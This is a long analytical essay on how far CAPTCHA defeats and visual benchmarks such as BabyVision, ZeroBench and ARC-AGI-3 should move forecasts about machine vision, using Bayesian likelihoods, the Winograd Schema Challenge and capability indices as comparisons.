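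The labels are too rough to establish that. Claude Opus 5 assigned them from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without the picture. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged only 40 tokens, or about 30 words, so there was little text from which to diagnose an error. One question was whether a diver could see a black fish above some coral. The reference answer is no, because the diver is swimming to the right and the fish is behind. GPT-6 Astra answered yes and described the fish as in front of the diver. It may have misread the diver's direction, an error of perception, or identified the direction correctly but failed to work out what lay ahead, an error of reasoning.

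The shares also depend on how one classifies the failures. In 21% of them, the model missed the decisive cue. Guo and colleagues don't count these as perceptual, although overlooking something is often a failure to see it. They do count as perceptual another 21%, in which the model misjudged sizes and distances or mistook an overlap in the picture for alignment in space. Some of those could be failures of spatial reasoning. Adding the first group would raise the perceptual share to about 75%, and removing the second would lower it to about 32%.

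The effect of tools on each type of error is better evidence about the causes. On 388 of the tasks, Guo and colleagues let four models work as agents that could crop, enlarge and otherwise examine the pictures. GPT-6 Astra still had the best score, at 59.3%. Across all four models, missed cues fell by 29% and misidentified objects or people by 19%, so some of those errors came from not looking closely enough. But the number of times a model mistook an overlap for alignment in space fell only from 102 to 101. Enlarging a flat picture adds no depth, though people usually judge depth correctly from the same picture. This fits the broad study of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model matched people on spatial relations in flat pictures but not in depth.

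### New rules, simple pictures

ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019, differs from CAPTCHAs because its pictures are easy to see but its rules are new. In the original version, the solver studies a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. One rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. Each puzzle uses a different rule, so practice on one gives limited help with another.

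Researchers often give these grids to language models as text, with a digit for the colour of each cell. A model that receives the row "0 3 0" can get the colour of the middle cell, green, without processing an image. Its score shows how well it finds rules, but not how well it sees. A person who solves the same puzzle on a screen has to do both, though seeing the grid is trivial.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the fixed examples with interactive environments that players have to explore. OpenAI's announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9%. OpenAI also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. He says the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and he describes its performance as effectively on a par with people's.

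The same model solved barely half of the tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, most of which any attentive adult can do. Evidently, a model that can discover an unfamiliar rule can't always answer an unfamiliar question about a photograph. ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence about how well a model handles new tasks, but it is evidence about new *visual* tasks only to the extent that the difficulty of its tasks lies in the picture.

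### How fast the tests fall

Jonathan Roberts and colleagues released ZeroBench in February 2025 as an "impossible" visual benchmark. Models of the time scored about zero, partly because the questions were meant to defeat them. By July 2026, according to Kimi, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 had each answered 23% of the main questions correctly in at least one of five attempts. With Python, Claude Fable 5 reached 46% and Kimi K3 41%.

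A pass@5 score of 23% means that the model was right on between 4.6% and 23% of its individual attempts, depending on whether it solved those questions once or every time. For a score of 46%, the range is 9.2–46%. Models have improved since 2025, but ZeroBench was still far from solved in July. Python made about as much difference as everything else that had changed since the benchmark's release.

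The table compares these benchmarks with CAPTCHAs from earlier sections.

| Test | Introduced | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 1997 | 99.8% on Google's hardest (2014) | 17 years |
| EZ-Gimpy, a text CAPTCHA at Yahoo | After September 2000 | 92% (2003) | About 3 years |
| reCAPTCHA's image challenges | 2014 | 100% (2024) | 10 years |
| ZeroBench | February 2025 | 23%, or 46% with Python, in five attempts (July 2026) | 17 months, unsolved |
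| BabyVision | January 2026 | 90.5% with Python (July 2026) | 6 months |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | October 2026 | 53.6% without tools | Unsolved at release |

Models went from far below human scores on BabyVision to near-human scores in about a twentieth of the time that reCAPTCHA's images lasted. The difference is partly due to measuring from the benchmark's release in 2026. Models had presumably been failing at children's puzzles such as mazes and shadow matching for years before anyone collected them into a benchmark. The best model could already solve half of BabyVision's puzzles when it was released, whereas software could hardly read distorted text when CAPTCHAs began using it.

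CAPTCHAs and BabyVision also have different thresholds for being beaten. Security researchers count a CAPTCHA as broken when a program solves it 1% of the time, and by that standard most CAPTCHAs fell much earlier than the table suggests. A website can also change its puzzles when bots get through, whereas BabyVision's 388 questions stay the same so that researchers can compare scores. Even so, six months is very short. Anyone who took the January result as a lasting limit of machine vision would have been wrong by the summer, at least for models with access to Python.

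### Better vision or more practice?

The models' vision may have improved in general, or developers may have trained them on the kinds of puzzle in the benchmark, which could also explain such a rapid rise. Developers could easily have known about the benchmark, because Chen and colleagues released their questions and described how to collect more, and five of them worked at Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3. None of this is evidence of cheating, and Kimi K3 scored below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But outsiders can't tell how much practice any of these models had. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Kimi K3's successor received substantially more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across hundreds of task domains, which could easily include visual puzzles.

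Both explanations can be true, because practice on hundreds of kinds of puzzle may be one way to improve vision. Researchers can write new questions to tell them apart. If a model has memorised BabyVision's answers, its score will drop on new questions of the same 22 kinds. If it has only practised those kinds, it will keep its score on the new questions but gain little on other visual tasks. If it sees better, it will gain on both. The comparison works only if every model has the same tools and the same number of attempts.

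Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on 1,400 questions similar to the benchmark's, and its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score for completing flat patterns rose from 23.3% to 45.0%, but its score for connecting lines fell from 12.3% to 3.5%. The overall gain was far short of 40 points, but a large developer could train a far bigger model on far more questions, so the experiment doesn't rule out targeted training as the main cause of such a rise. The results do suggest that targeted training helps unevenly. Scores for each of the 22 kinds of puzzle would therefore be useful evidence, but Kimi's developer reports only the total.

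The next table compares the same models across tests. The scores for *Humanity's Sixth Sense* come from Guo and colleagues, and the others come from Kimi. PerceptionBench is Moonshot AI's private test of basic visual abilities.

| Model | BabyVision, with Python | PerceptionBench | *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 57.2% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 59.7% | 30.0% |
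| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 58.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 47.2% | 23.5% |

A score near 90% on BabyVision doesn't mean that a model can handle whatever visual task comes next. But the drop in scores from left to right doesn't prove targeted training, since the tests differ in difficulty and in the tools allowed. There is slight evidence for the other explanation, because the models rank in the same order on BabyVision and *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. If BabyVision scores reflected only practice on its puzzles, they would be a poor guide to the order on such a different test. However, neighbouring scores in the last column are close enough that a rerun might change the order.

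The best evidence of a general improvement comes from comparing models on unpublished tasks. Before releasing their benchmark, Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra under the same conditions, so neither model can have trained on its questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, a difference far larger than the margins of error of about four points. Training aimed at a published puzzle type can't explain that gain, although OpenAI might have used similar questions of its own. The improvement didn't extend to every new model. GPT-6 Sol, from the same generation as GPT-6 Astra, scored only 31.2%.

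## How far a CAPTCHA milestone should move a forecast

GPT-6 Astra's gain on unpublished tasks is better evidence about machine vision than a pass on a familiar CAPTCHA would be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, can put a number on the difference. A result supports the claim that an ability exists to the extent that it is likelier with the ability than without it:

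odds after = odds before × P(result | ability) / P(result | no ability).

Suppose a forecaster gives a new model a 10% chance of having general human-level vision, meaning it would handle new visual tasks about as well as people do. She then learns that it has passed a well-known CAPTCHA. She assumes that a model with general vision would pass 95% of the time. For a model without it, she assumes 70%, because special training, a shortcut or a few retries could also get it through. The pass therefore multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Her odds go from 1 to 9 to 1.36 to 9, which raises her estimate to about 13%.

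If she had learned instead that the model solved many unseen types of puzzle on the first attempt, she might put the likelihoods at 0.90 and 0.10. Their ratio is 9, which makes the odds even and raises her estimate to 50%.

Nobody has measured these likelihoods. They are assumptions, and the answer changes a good deal with them.

| Result | Likelihood with general vision | Likelihood without | Estimate, starting from 10% |
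|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a fixed CAPTCHA | 0.95 | 0.70 | 13% |
| Passes it after training on its generator | 0.95 | 0.95 | 10% |
| Fails it | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2% |
| Solves many unseen types on the first attempt | 0.90 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Solves the same types a year after their publication | 0.90 | 0.50 | 17% |

A failure on the fixed CAPTCHA moves the estimate further than a pass, because a model with general vision should hardly ever fail it. But this assumes that poor vision caused the failure. If a model with general vision would fail 30% of the time because it misclicks or runs out of time, and other models would fail 50% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate only to 6%.

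The 0.70 also depends on the date. In 2000, a forecaster who had never seen a program read distorted text might have used 0.05 instead, and the same pass would have raised her forecast from 10% to 68%. She would have been badly wrong because she didn't know how well narrow solvers could do.

If a model without general vision has a 20% chance of beating any one CAPTCHA game, and ten people try it on ten different games, the chance of at least one success is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only the successes become news, the forecaster should use 89% as the chance of hearing about a success even though the model lacks general vision.

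A CAPTCHA milestone usually moves a forecast about later models, such as whether any model will have general vision by the end of 2028, less than it moves the estimate for the model that reached it. Today's model may fail and a later one may still develop general vision, or today's may pass because of narrow training that doesn't help later models develop it. The likelihood of the milestone if the forecast comes true is therefore closer to its likelihood if the forecast doesn't.

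### What failures imply about other skills

How far a failure should move a forecast depends on which ability is being forecast. Suppose a forecaster is 50% sure that a model has reliable vision. She expects a model with reliable vision to miss a certain counting puzzle 10% of the time and a model without it to miss 80% of the time, so a miss lowers her estimate to 11%. Suppose she is also 50% sure that the model can do olympiad mathematics, and expects a miss from 70% of models that can and 75% of models that can't. The same miss then lowers that estimate only to 48%.

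The assumption that the two abilities can develop separately has good support. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that a version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people. Coding has also advanced separately from vision. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* called Claude Fable 5 a big step forward in coding. It found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the previous year's models had failed, but rated their geometric reasoning as about equal to young children's.

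The same article suggests that if models get dramatically better at mathematics and coding but only a little better at images, truly general intelligence may still be far away. That inference is sound for a forecast about AI that is competent at everything, but it doesn't help with a forecast about mathematics. Its premise has also weakened since June, because GPT-6 Astra improved sharply on visual tasks too.

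Models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so a visual score is some guide to other skills. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. But part of the correlation probably arises because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, and that part doesn't help a forecaster who already knows a model's age.

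Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, much weaker pattern after removing this common factor. It separated models that were good at acting as agents from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics, with several Claude models at one end and GPT-5 at the other. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it puts vision on the same side as mathematics and opposite OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a computer by looking at its screen, so a high OSWorld score isn't a substitute for a direct measure of how well a model sees.

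Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves all the others. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately and happen to work on all of them. A visual milestone should move a forecast more in the deep world, because there it suggests that other abilities have improved too. Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds, though Epoch AI counts the second pattern as slight evidence for the contingent one.

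### Moravec's observation

Some people would give visual milestones extra weight because they expect perception to be among the last abilities machines acquire. The idea goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. If this pattern always held, a machine that saw as well as people would have little left to learn.

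AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested it. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find these tasks uninteresting and leave them out. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they suggest an inverse relation between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. CAPTCHAs are an extreme case. Their designers look only for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, so no number of machine failures on CAPTCHAs could confirm Moravec's observation.

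A weaker version of Moravec's paradox claims only that human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, contrasts multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, with outlining every cat in a photograph, on which they matched people only in the 2010s. This version is easier to defend, but it doesn't imply that machines will master perception last.

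The original still largely fits for mobility. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, although they reach 89.4% on a benchmark of simulated manipulation. When Anthropic had language models control robots through low-level commands, newer models were better at reaching and grasping but finished the whole task at most 5.5% of the time. Self-driving cars are an exception, with Waymo providing about 450,000 trips a week.

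The evidence on perception is mixed. BabyVision's first results, which The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reported in January 2026, might have seemed to support Moravec's paradox, but within six months models with Python had nearly caught up with adults. AI as Normal Technology makes a similar point about the sudden improvement in object recognition around 2012, after which people stopped citing computer vision as an example of the paradox. The main ideas behind that improvement existed before Moravec's book came out. Anyone using his observation to predict how long vision would stay hard would have had no warning of the improvement.

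### What followed when CAPTCHAs fell

People who made predictions about CAPTCHAs were usually thinking about either the intelligence of machines or the future of websites. *Bypassing Captcha By Machine A Proof For Passing The Turing Test* (2014) is an example of the first. It argues that a system that can bypass a CAPTCHA is intelligent, because the website can't distinguish it from a human being. This doesn't follow, because the website has compared the two on only one kind of puzzle. The inventors of CAPTCHAs had a more modest hope, that every break would solve a hard AI problem, but narrow solvers often broke CAPTCHAs without solving one.

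The second kind of prediction did better. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) predicted that constant updates would make CAPTCHAs too hard even for people within years, so websites would need new ways to tell people from machines. According to *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023), software had broken most text CAPTCHAs by 2014. Google reported its 99.8% result that year and moved to analysing visitors' behaviour, which had become the dominant approach by 2021, according to *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All*. But websites changed the test before text CAPTCHAs could become unreadable to people in general.

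Machines could solve text CAPTCHAs by 2014, but twelve years later leading models still mixed up winding lines that a small child could trace. A forecaster who concluded from the 2014 result that human-level vision was close would have been more than a decade early.

She would have done better to ask how the program worked. Google's network used deep learning, the method behind the improvement in object recognition two years earlier, and the same design had already read house numbers. The result was weak evidence that one program could see in general, but good evidence that deep learning could handle one visual task after another, given enough labelled images. Later results confirmed this.

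Within two years of the 100% result on reCAPTCHA's image grids, general-purpose models could solve visual CAPTCHAs without special training. These vision-language models came from a separate line of work that was already under way, not from the narrow reCAPTCHA solver. A forecaster who expected broader machine vision soon after 2024 would have been partly right, but the reCAPTCHA result gave little reason to expect it.

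### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The closest parallel is a language test based on Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. In 2010, Hector Levesque proposed replacing Turing's test with such sentences. He thought a machine could reliably tell what the pronoun referred to only if it had common sense, such as knowing how objects fit into containers.

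To guard against simple tricks, the Winograd Schema Challenge used one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a rule such as "pick the last thing mentioned" would be right half the time. At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) records scores of 72.5% on the standard set in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. Two of its five authors had helped develop the challenge, and the paper concludes that solving it isn't a substitute for common sense, "let alone for intelligence".

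Douglas Hofstadter warned of this at the start, writing to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would attract clever engineers who would find tricks for one narrow problem without addressing the problem of understanding. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the challenge's creators whether a system's success would by itself convince them that it was intelligent. Anyone who answers no before the test believes that a system without intelligence has a fair chance of passing, and should expect to learn little from a pass.

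Kocijan and colleagues draw several lessons from the Winograd Schema Challenge that apply to CAPTCHAs almost unchanged. Researchers had never established a close connection between the test and the ability they cared about. They had assumed that machines must use common sense to resolve the ambiguous pronouns in its sentences because people do. The sentences also left out many areas of common sense, partly because good ones were hard to write. And the test was easy to score, which tends to make a test easier to pass without the intended ability. A CAPTCHA can't avoid that last problem because a program has to grade it.

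However, the parallel also shows that a forecaster who dismisses a milestone can miss useful evidence. The systems that won in 2019 began as language models trained on large amounts of text and were then trained specifically on pronouns. Epoch AI recalls that models of this sort were overtaking specialised programs on one language task after another. Today's general-purpose models descend from them. The 90.1% score was poor evidence of common sense, but a forecaster who looked at the method could have found good reason to expect broader language abilities. Kocijan and colleagues' doubts about whether models reason consistently predate several generations of models, so they can't settle that question now, but their objection to inferring common sense from this one test still holds.

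### Indices, task lengths and whole jobs

Forecasters also have evidence that depends less on a single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. In September 2026, it covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 reached about 162 in June 2026.

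A CAPTCHA solver would barely affect this index. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be included. That makes the index more robust than any one milestone. But only a handful of the 59 benchmarks depend on pictures, and none consists of CAPTCHAs, so a large improvement in vision could also leave the index nearly unchanged.

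The index has other limits. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks without making it better in general. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the distance between two scores depends on how statisticians built the scale. A gain of fourteen points a year is evidence of steady progress, but it doesn't show how far models remain from human ability.

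The research organisation METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at such tasks half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) models the chance of success on a task of length t as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t))),

where h is the horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For multiple-choice tests it also allows for guessing. In March 2025, the best models had horizons of around 100 minutes in software and about 50 times less in visual computer use, or roughly two minutes. With METR's typical β of 0.6, a model would complete 94% of four-minute software tasks but only 35% of four-minute tasks on a screen.

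The two horizons were growing at similar rates, so METR put computer use about two years behind, though it cautions that its data for this domain are especially uncertain. The delay also can't be attributed to vision alone. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, but agents also did badly on a test where they could read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at it. The gap has since narrowed on at least one measure, OSWorld, where Stanford HAI reports that accuracy rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of people.

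Task length may be the wrong measure for vision. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 81.7% on questions about videos shorter than two minutes to 67.4% on questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A hard visual question can take a person two seconds. METR also points out that researchers deliberately made some visual puzzles harder for AI than for people, so they may not represent useful work. CAPTCHAs are also designed to be harder for machines than for people, so they may not represent useful work either.

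Whole jobs are a more direct test of economic usefulness. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had led a broad comparison of visual abilities two or three months earlier, so good vision evidently isn't enough to score well. A high score is strong evidence for a forecast about remote work because it takes many skills at once, but a low score is harder to interpret because any one of those skills could be missing.

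All these measures inherit the flaws of the tests they use. Stanford HAI lists several in its 2026 report:

- Models reach the top of a test so quickly that it stops separating them.
- Test questions leak into training data.
- Developers report better results than independent testers obtain.
- Some widely used benchmarks contain many invalid questions.

The error rates that Stanford HAI gives, from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on another, GSM8K, may not be shares of all the questions in each test. Its chart labels them "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real errors among the 50 questions that a detection method ranks as most suspicious. If so, far fewer than 42% of all GSM8K's questions may be invalid. FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, is a clearer case. Epoch AI gives an error rate of 43% for most of the first version and rescales the scores to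 compensate.

Leaked answers make a high score more likely for a model that lacks the ability being tested, while invalid questions make a high score less likely for a model that has it, since even a perfect solver would disagree with the answer key. A forecaster who ignores both flaws can raise a forecast too much after a high score and lower it too much after a low one.

### What current forecasts rest on

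The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated its predictions in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. The biggest reason for the change was a METR report estimating that Anthropic's AI progress had become about twice as fast. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Under their most aggressive model three months earlier, the chance of that was less than 4%.

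Their summary also extrapolates the quality of AI's research judgement, the speed-up that staff report, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, and the relation between research speed and the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), their August update, relied on coding tasks, coding speed and revenue. None of these measures perception. Vision affects these forecasts only indirectly, through the few visual benchmarks in Epoch's index and whatever visual work AI research requires.

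That is reasonable for AI research, which is mostly code, text and numbers. It is less obviously reasonable for the group's other forecast, a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, which includes reading scans, checking drawings and inspecting photographs. If models still misjudged depth or miscounted crowded scenes in 2027, the forecast about AI research could come true even though the one about white-collar work failed.

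Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a similarly broad target. Its panel considered AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expected it in 2047. The published highlights discuss METR's software tasks but not perception, even though one occupation that relies on expert vision, such as pathology, could delay the milestone.

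The survey also shows how quickly such evidence goes out of date. Before the panel had finished answering in May, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model at an 80% success rate, already close to the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

A pass on a familiar CAPTCHA should therefore barely change the forecast for AI researchers. First-attempt passes on many new visual tasks should move the broader forecasts more, because weak vision is one thing that could delay what they predict. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly warns about its own measure that success on eight-hour software tasks doesn't imply that AI can automate every job, since abilities vary by orders of magnitude between domains.

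### Have sceptics moved the goalposts?

People impressed by these defeats often complain that sceptics change their standards whenever machines meet them. Reading distorted text, recognising buses and resolving pronouns each looked like a sign of humanlike ability, but critics called each one a trick once machines could do it. If a sceptic won't name any result that would change her mind, no evidence can count against her view. Someone who thought a machine was very unlikely to pass without general vision can't fairly decide afterwards that it was likely all along.

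The other side replies that the tests were poor proxies from the start. The best evidence is that critics objected before machines passed them. Hofstadter made his objection in 2011, eight years before machines beat the Winograd schemas, and Block had argued in 1981 that no record of correct behaviour could prove intelligence. Neither changed the standard after machines had met it. Designers who change a CAPTCHA after bots get through aren't being unfair either, since they want to protect a website and never promised to declare a winner.

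Both complaints can be fair, because they concern different forecasts. Sceptics have mostly been right about whether a particular pass demonstrated general vision. But people who expected slow progress have repeatedly misjudged how long the next test would last, most recently with BabyVision. A long series of defeats is good evidence that the next fixed test will be beaten soon, even if none of them is good evidence that machines see as people do. It should also make everyone more careful about calling a new test decisive.

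The practical remedy is for both sides to write down their likelihoods before the result. A sceptic can then dismiss a pass if they had put its chance without general vision at 0.70, but not if they had put it at 0.10.

### What makes a milestone informative

**Unseen generators** do the most to keep the second likelihood low. A test might use 20 new types of puzzle, written after the model's release by people who never tried them on a model. If a model without general vision has an independent 80% chance of mastering each type, it would master all 20 only 1.2% of the time (0.8²⁰). A model with general vision and a 99% chance on each type would do so 82% of the time. Mastering all 20 would then raise the forecaster's 10% to 89%. Real puzzles share features, so the true figure would be lower, but 20 types from different designers are still much stronger evidence than 20,000 images from one.

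Reports should give the first-attempt score even when the website allows retries, because retries help weak systems more than strong ones.

A report of a model's score needs a matched human baseline, because 80% could be better or worse than human performance. If the puzzles were kept only because models failed them, the report also has to disclose this.

The time a model takes and the tools it uses determine which ability a CAPTCHA result measures. A model that takes 15 minutes and writes its own image-processing program may be very useful, but it hasn't shown that it can understand a picture at a glance. A report of the result should give the model's score with and without such tools, the time per puzzle, and the number of failures caused by clicking errors or expired sessions. A forecaster can then choose likelihoods for the claim she cares about, such as that the model can get past a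 website's checks or that it can handle a picture unlike any it has seen.
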